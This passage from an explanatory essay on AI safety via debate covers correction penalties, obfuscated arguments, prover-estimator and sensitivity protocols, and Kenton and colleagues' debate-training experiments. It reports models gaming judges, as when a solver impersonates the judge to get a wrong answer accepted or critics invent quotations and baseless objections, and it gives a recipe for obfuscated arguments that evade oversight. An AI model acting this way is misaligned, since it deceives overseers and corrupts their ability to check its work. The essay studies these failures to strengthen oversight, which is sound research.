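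The developer could also let debaters correct themselves. After Alice objects, Bob would have one chance to withdraw the false statement and give a better reason. He could continue if he accepted the correction, but would lose if he kept insisting that 9 is prime. The judge could then tell a mistake from persistent denial without having to work out what either debater believes.

Letting debaters correct claims without penalty would encourage them to make doubtful claims and withdraw only the ones the opponent notices. Suppose a false claim raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if nobody notices it, and opponents notice 80% of them. Without a penalty, each false claim adds 2 points on average. A penalty of 2.5 points for each correction would cancel that gain. An honest debater who slips once would lose 2.5 points and could still win the debate.

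The penalty would have to rise if opponents noticed fewer false claims. At a detection rate of 20%, it would be 40 points, and honest debaters would again lose many points for small mistakes. Corrections can therefore carry the smallest penalty on evident facts, where an opponent is most likely to notice the error and the judge can confirm it.

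## Whether the rules limit what a persistent denier can gain

Rules on stopping, conceding and judging can limit how much of the overseer's time a persistent denier uses, how often its false claim wins, and how much reward it earns in training. A rule may limit one of these without limiting the others. For example, capping the number of turns only saves the overseer's time.

The case for all three limits rests on five premises:

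1. The debate ends after a limited amount of work for the judge.
2. An honest opponent finds the flaw in a false claim and leads the debate to it.
3. The final claim is evident to the judge.
4. The judge decides it correctly.
5. The verdict changes how the model behaves.

The first premise is enough to limit the cost. The first four together limit how often a false claim wins, and therefore the reward for defending one. A low reward will make the model stop only if the fifth premise also holds.

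The first four premises seem to hold in the argument about 9, because Bob knows where the mistake is and the judge can multiply 3 by 3. Alice would do better to look for a dispute in which one of those premises fails.

### What a denier costs the overseer

A turn limit will end any debate, but it may leave the judge with nothing to check. The OpenAI researchers who ran the physics debates noticed one way this could happen, which they called looping. If a randomly selected debater picks the next part of the argument to discuss, a dishonest debater can pick the same question every time. The researchers addressed this by deducting a small part of a debater's score for each choice and ending the debate if neither side would accept the deduction.

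Suppose each repetition carries a penalty of 0.01 and a win is worth 1. If Alice has a 2% chance of winning, her expected winnings are 0.02, and two repetitions cancel them. Bob, with a 98% chance, can continue and still expect a net gain.

Even a finite debate can be far too long for a person to read. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes debates in which the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. In the simplest case, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is not much more than solving it alone. The dishonest debater can lose even with unlimited computing power. The 2018 proofs had also allowed the honest debater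 unlimited power, which no real model has.

One example is a long legal contract drafted by a model. A person would read only a small, fixed number of its sentences, however long the contract is. Alice gains nothing by persisting under these rules, because once she has written that 9 is prime, Bob can point to that line and the judge can check it by multiplying 3 by 3, without hearing from her again.

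The drawback is that someone must write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large piece of software, the model would have to document how and why every part works. Narrowing the argument in rounds avoids this, because debaters only have to write out the parts they dispute.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use a finer measure of the judge's work, called debate query complexity. It is the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose Alice performs a calculation with 1,024 simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and writes down every gate's output. Bob names a gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads 13 bits: ten to learn which gate Bob means, one for the output Alice gave, and two for the inputs. For a calculation with s gates,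 the debate query complexity is at most log₂(s) + 3.

For an input of a million bits, they estimate that the judge needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is a little optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum if the answer depends on every bit of the input, and their formula gives 43 for a calculation with a trillion gates. But 43 is still very few, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the length of the transcript, so Alice could repeat herself a thousand times without increasing it.

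These results assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A human judge also has to understand sentences, which takes longer than reading bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few queries. Still, the limit on how much work a denier can create for the judge is the most secure of the three, provided the judge reads only the disputed step. A judge who reads everything has to read each repetition the turn limit allows.

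### When the opponent can't find the flaw

Both methods work only if Bob can point to the flawed step. He can do this when Alice says that 9 is prime, but not when she uses an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can locate.

The OpenAI researchers gave a recipe for making one. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks an unrelated statement, A, that neither debater can settle, and makes two claims:

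- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. The first fails if A is false, and the second fails if A is true, because F is false. Bob knows that one is wrong but can't tell which. Alice can then support each claim with two more, built in the same way, so that one claim in four is false, then one in eight, and so on.

The chance of following such a flaw to the end falls quickly. The table assumes that the debaters halve an argument ten times and that Bob has the same chance of choosing the faulty half each time. It also assumes that the judge gets 2% of final claims wrong, and that Alice should win if the debate ends on a correct step.

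| Bob's chance of choosing correctly each time | Chance that he reaches the flaw | Alice's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 98% |

Flat denial of an evident fact belongs in the first row. With an obfuscated argument, Alice wins about two debates in three even if Bob is right nine times out of ten at each step, so she gains far more from obscurity than from flat denial. Rules against repetition and unsupported denials don't help against an obfuscated argument, because Alice gives a new reason at every step.

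Fewer steps would help Bob. If the debaters divided the argument into four parts at each step, and he still chose the right part 90% of the time, he would reach the flaw in 59% of debates. But the judge might then have to check a larger final claim, and choosing among four parts may be harder than choosing between two.

### Making the other side locate the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the flaw. They first released the protocol in 2025. It has two roles:

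1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the result.

Suppose Alice is the prover and uses the recipe above. Bob can give each of her two claims a probability of 50% instead of saying which one is false. Alice must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong. She doesn't know which claim is false either, so on average she can't gain by picking one. If neither side can find an error, Bob wins. He needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

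A persistent denier might instead take the estimator's role and give every claim a low probability. If it gives a 1% chance that 3 times 3 is 9, the honest prover picks that claim and the judge checks it. The denier is harder to catch if it underrates every claim only slightly. If an argument depends on 100 independent claims, all of which the honest prover is certain of, and the estimator rates each at 99%, no single rating looks unreasonable, but the chance that all the claims are true falls to about 37%.

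The protocol therefore requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs only 60 of the 100 claims would easily survive the estimator's changes. A true answer may lose if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. An honest estimator can still, on average, beat a false argument, stable or not.

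An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined the stability condition with conditional probabilities, which depend on whether other claims are true. The July 2026 version uses each claim's overall probability instead.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one part to debate further.

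The example is a claim that most of the published papers on a subject support a certain statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 are sound and support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single error might overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object to the 50-paper argument without finding the bad paper.

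Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is about 4 in the first example. If each level of the argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of choosing a false part each time. After d levels, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels like the one above, that is 1 in 64, so he would need about 190 tries to have a 95% chance of finding a false claim, far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

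The saving disappears when every step of a long calculation must be right. Halving the calculation gives two parts that must both be correct, so ρ is 2. After ten halvings, Bob is guaranteed only a 1 in 1,024 chance, the same as guessing. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can collect human judgments but has no other information about how people reach them. If Bob has no idea where the mistake is, he may have to search the whole calculation.

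The newer protocol has two advantages for honest debaters over the earlier prover-estimator protocol. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, rather than on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. In the prover-estimator protocol, the estimator's winning strategy can depend on the prover's in complicated ways, which may make it harder to learn.

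These are mathematical results, and a trained model may not find the strategy they describe. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with language models and reinforcement learning, and tested it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

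### When nobody argues for the truth

All of these protocols also need at least one debater to argue honestly. If Alice and Bob both deny the same fact, as when neither of them counted 2 as a prime, the debate takes the judge very little effort, but the false claim wins unless the judge questions what they agree on.

A judge could check some of the claims the debaters agree on. If a debate ends with 20 agreed claims, one of which is false, checking three at random would find the false one only 15% of the time. Random checks are therefore a weak defence against a single false claim, although they may reveal that a model makes false claims often.

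A person with only one model has to rely on checks of this kind, because no opponent is there to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a paper from September 2026, describes a protocol for this situation. The person decides in advance how much evidence is enough and how many rounds to allow, then chooses what to check. The rules are:

- Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the total reaches the threshold.
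- One failed check leads to rejection.
- If the rounds run out first, the person also rejects the claim.

A check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim could pass it, whatever the model says. A confident assurance has no such limit, so it isn't evidence. If Alice refused to discuss 3 times 3 until the rounds ran out, she would lose. The protocol limits both the number of rounds she can use up by denying the fact and her chance of winning, even if she never concedes.

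Good enough checks are hard to find. The paper gives the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. If the same requirement can be picked more than once, the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 20 requirements. If the schedule broke five of them, 11 random checks would be enough.

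More checks also make it easier to reject a true claim by accident. If each check of a perfect schedule has a 1% chance of going wrong, because the model answers badly or the organiser makes a mistake, the schedule passes 11 checks about 90% of the time but 59 checks only about 55%.

Some problems have much better tests. To check the product of two large grids of numbers, a person can use Freivalds' method, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers and compares the results. Each test catches a wrong product at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. The chance that a wrong product passes five tests, each with a new random column, is at most 1 in 32.

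The paper proves that these limits hold even if the model chooses its answers to mislead, but each user has to show that the limits are right for the task. Its simulations used a second model in place of the person, so they don't show how reliably people would carry out the checks. The second model rejected most of the wrong answers that the first was told to defend. On ordinary questions, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

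### How training can reward denial

The third and fourth premises depend on the judge, who might merely summarise the disagreement, as judges often did in Elasky and colleagues' less successful debates. In training, a judge's errors also affect later debates, because the model learns to repeat whatever won.

Suppose Bob always finds the flaw and the judge errs 2% of the time. If Alice says there are nine primes up to 20 and then denies her mistake, she earns 0.02 on average. She earns nothing if she says nine and concedes, and 0.98 on average if she says eight. Training therefore pushes her strongly towards a better first answer and weakly towards defending a bad one, so it could make her right more often and also more stubborn when she is wrong.

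A critic that can only object to someone else's solution has no answer of its own to change for a higher reward. If the solution is right, the critic can either concede and earn nothing or deny it, which earns a reward only if the judge errs. A penalty for losing would discourage this denial if the penalty fell within the range calculated earlier.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success, but its debaters defended assigned answers to questions about stories. The debate-training experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 is more useful here because the solver chose its own answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training.

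The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The critic lost part of its reward if it exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. For comparison, the researchers trained one version with a judge but no critic, and another with rewards based on the correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the solver's original answer was right and to ignore persuasive language. They also warned it that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. In debates where the solver could reply, they told the judge to ignore who spoke last and to remember that the solver had to defend its answer even if that answer was wrong. A judge that followed these instructions perfectly would give no credit for persistence.

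| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The difference of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate how certain it is, because they treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

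The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell even as its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. This stability is valuable because a developer working on problems with unknown answers can't tell when to stop training.

The solver without a critic learned some crude tricks, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch if the secretary has already typed letter 8. The solver answered 128 and wrote that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic good. The judge accepted the answer. The correct answer is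 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might deliver it at any time in the afternoon. The solver had assumed that the secretary would type it first after lunch.

In the debates, the solver mostly stopped doing this, though it still took shortcuts. In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost all the problems. Kenton and colleagues now expect training with debate to produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the rules restrict the critic. Word limits prevented this in the main experiment, but they leave an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

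The clearest evidence about denying plain facts comes from a version with a weaker judge. The researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The judge could have checked the quotations against the solution, but it was easily persuaded. Denying evident facts therefore became a successful strategy, even under a word limit.

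The solver's replies largely made up for the weaker judge, but the solver also learned questionable tactics, including bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Software that checked quotations would have dealt with invented ones more directly, without making the judge read another argument.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar, concurrent experiment by others on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more correct solutions. In the longer debates, the critic often agreed at first that a solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn. Making concessions binding or giving the solver the last word would have blocked this tactic.

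In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than training with a judge alone, and sometimes did worse. Giving the solver a critic that didn't learn alongside it had the same result.

### Whether a dishonest model has a reason to improve

The OpenAI researchers had worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give a debater no reason to lie less. How serious this is depends on how many lies her opponent, Bob, catches. Suppose a debater loses as soon as Bob catches one lie, and he has a 30% chance of catching each. She escapes 3% of the time if she tells ten lies, 17% if she tells five, and 70% if she tells one, so each lie she drops improves her chances. If Bob catches every lie, all three debaters always lose, and training cannot favour the most honest of them.

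A developer could avoid this by giving partial credit for making fewer false statements. Averaging the judge's eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, also produces partial rewards. But those rewards measure how much the judge doubts an answer, so a well-hidden lie may earn a higher reward than an obvious mistake.

To test a dishonest starting point, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to hide an error in its work and give a wrong final answer. At first it often obeyed, sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Its accuracy started much lower than that of a solver with normal instructions, but training brought it to about the same peak. In this case, the judge's verdicts were enough to train the model to ignore an instruction to deceive.

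The critic also received a dishonest instruction in a version with the weakened judge. Training did not correct the critic, which kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge accepted. The solver still became more accurate. The same model played both roles, so it learned to solve problems correctly while continuing to deny correct solutions as the critic.

### What a verdict changes

Losing a debate doesn't make Alice accept that 9 is not prime. If the developer uses the verdict only to reject her answer, the overseer avoids one mistake, but the model stays the same. It may deny the same fact in a later debate, and the judge would have to read the denial again.

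If the developer trains Alice on the verdict, she becomes less likely to do whatever lost her the debate. She might learn to count eight primes, but she might also learn to choose a fact the judge is worse at checking, or to hide her mistake in a longer argument. Each of these would raise her reward, so the developer can't tell from a rising reward which one she has learned.

There is some reason to worry that a trick for denying one fact might work on many others. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, a model rewarded for correct answers improved much more on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

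The solver's recovery from its instruction to be dishonest is more encouraging, but the researchers call this a fairly mild test. The model could already solve many of the problems, and its dishonesty came only from its instructions. The researchers haven't tested a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training. Such a model might hold to a falsehood more firmly, or tell the truth only in situations that resemble a debate.

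A developer who wants to rely on the trained model also needs it to stay honest after the debates stop, when no opponent is there to challenge it. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on new problems, but these were the same kind of mathematics problems as in training. They warn that judges may find it much harder to tell good reasoning from persuasive writing when a question has no definite answer. A developer could continue to have a sample of the model's answers debated and checked after release, but this would again take the overseer's time.

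Some errors will remain even if training goes well. The prover-estimator guarantee is meant to make debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions. If 0.1% of a model's million answers are false, that is still 1,000 false answers. This may be acceptable for homework help, where a student can correct a mistake later, but not for a system that could do lasting harm with one false answer. Li and colleagues offer a guarantee for each question, but it applies only when the argument isn't too sensitive to small errors and the honest debater follows the prescribed search.
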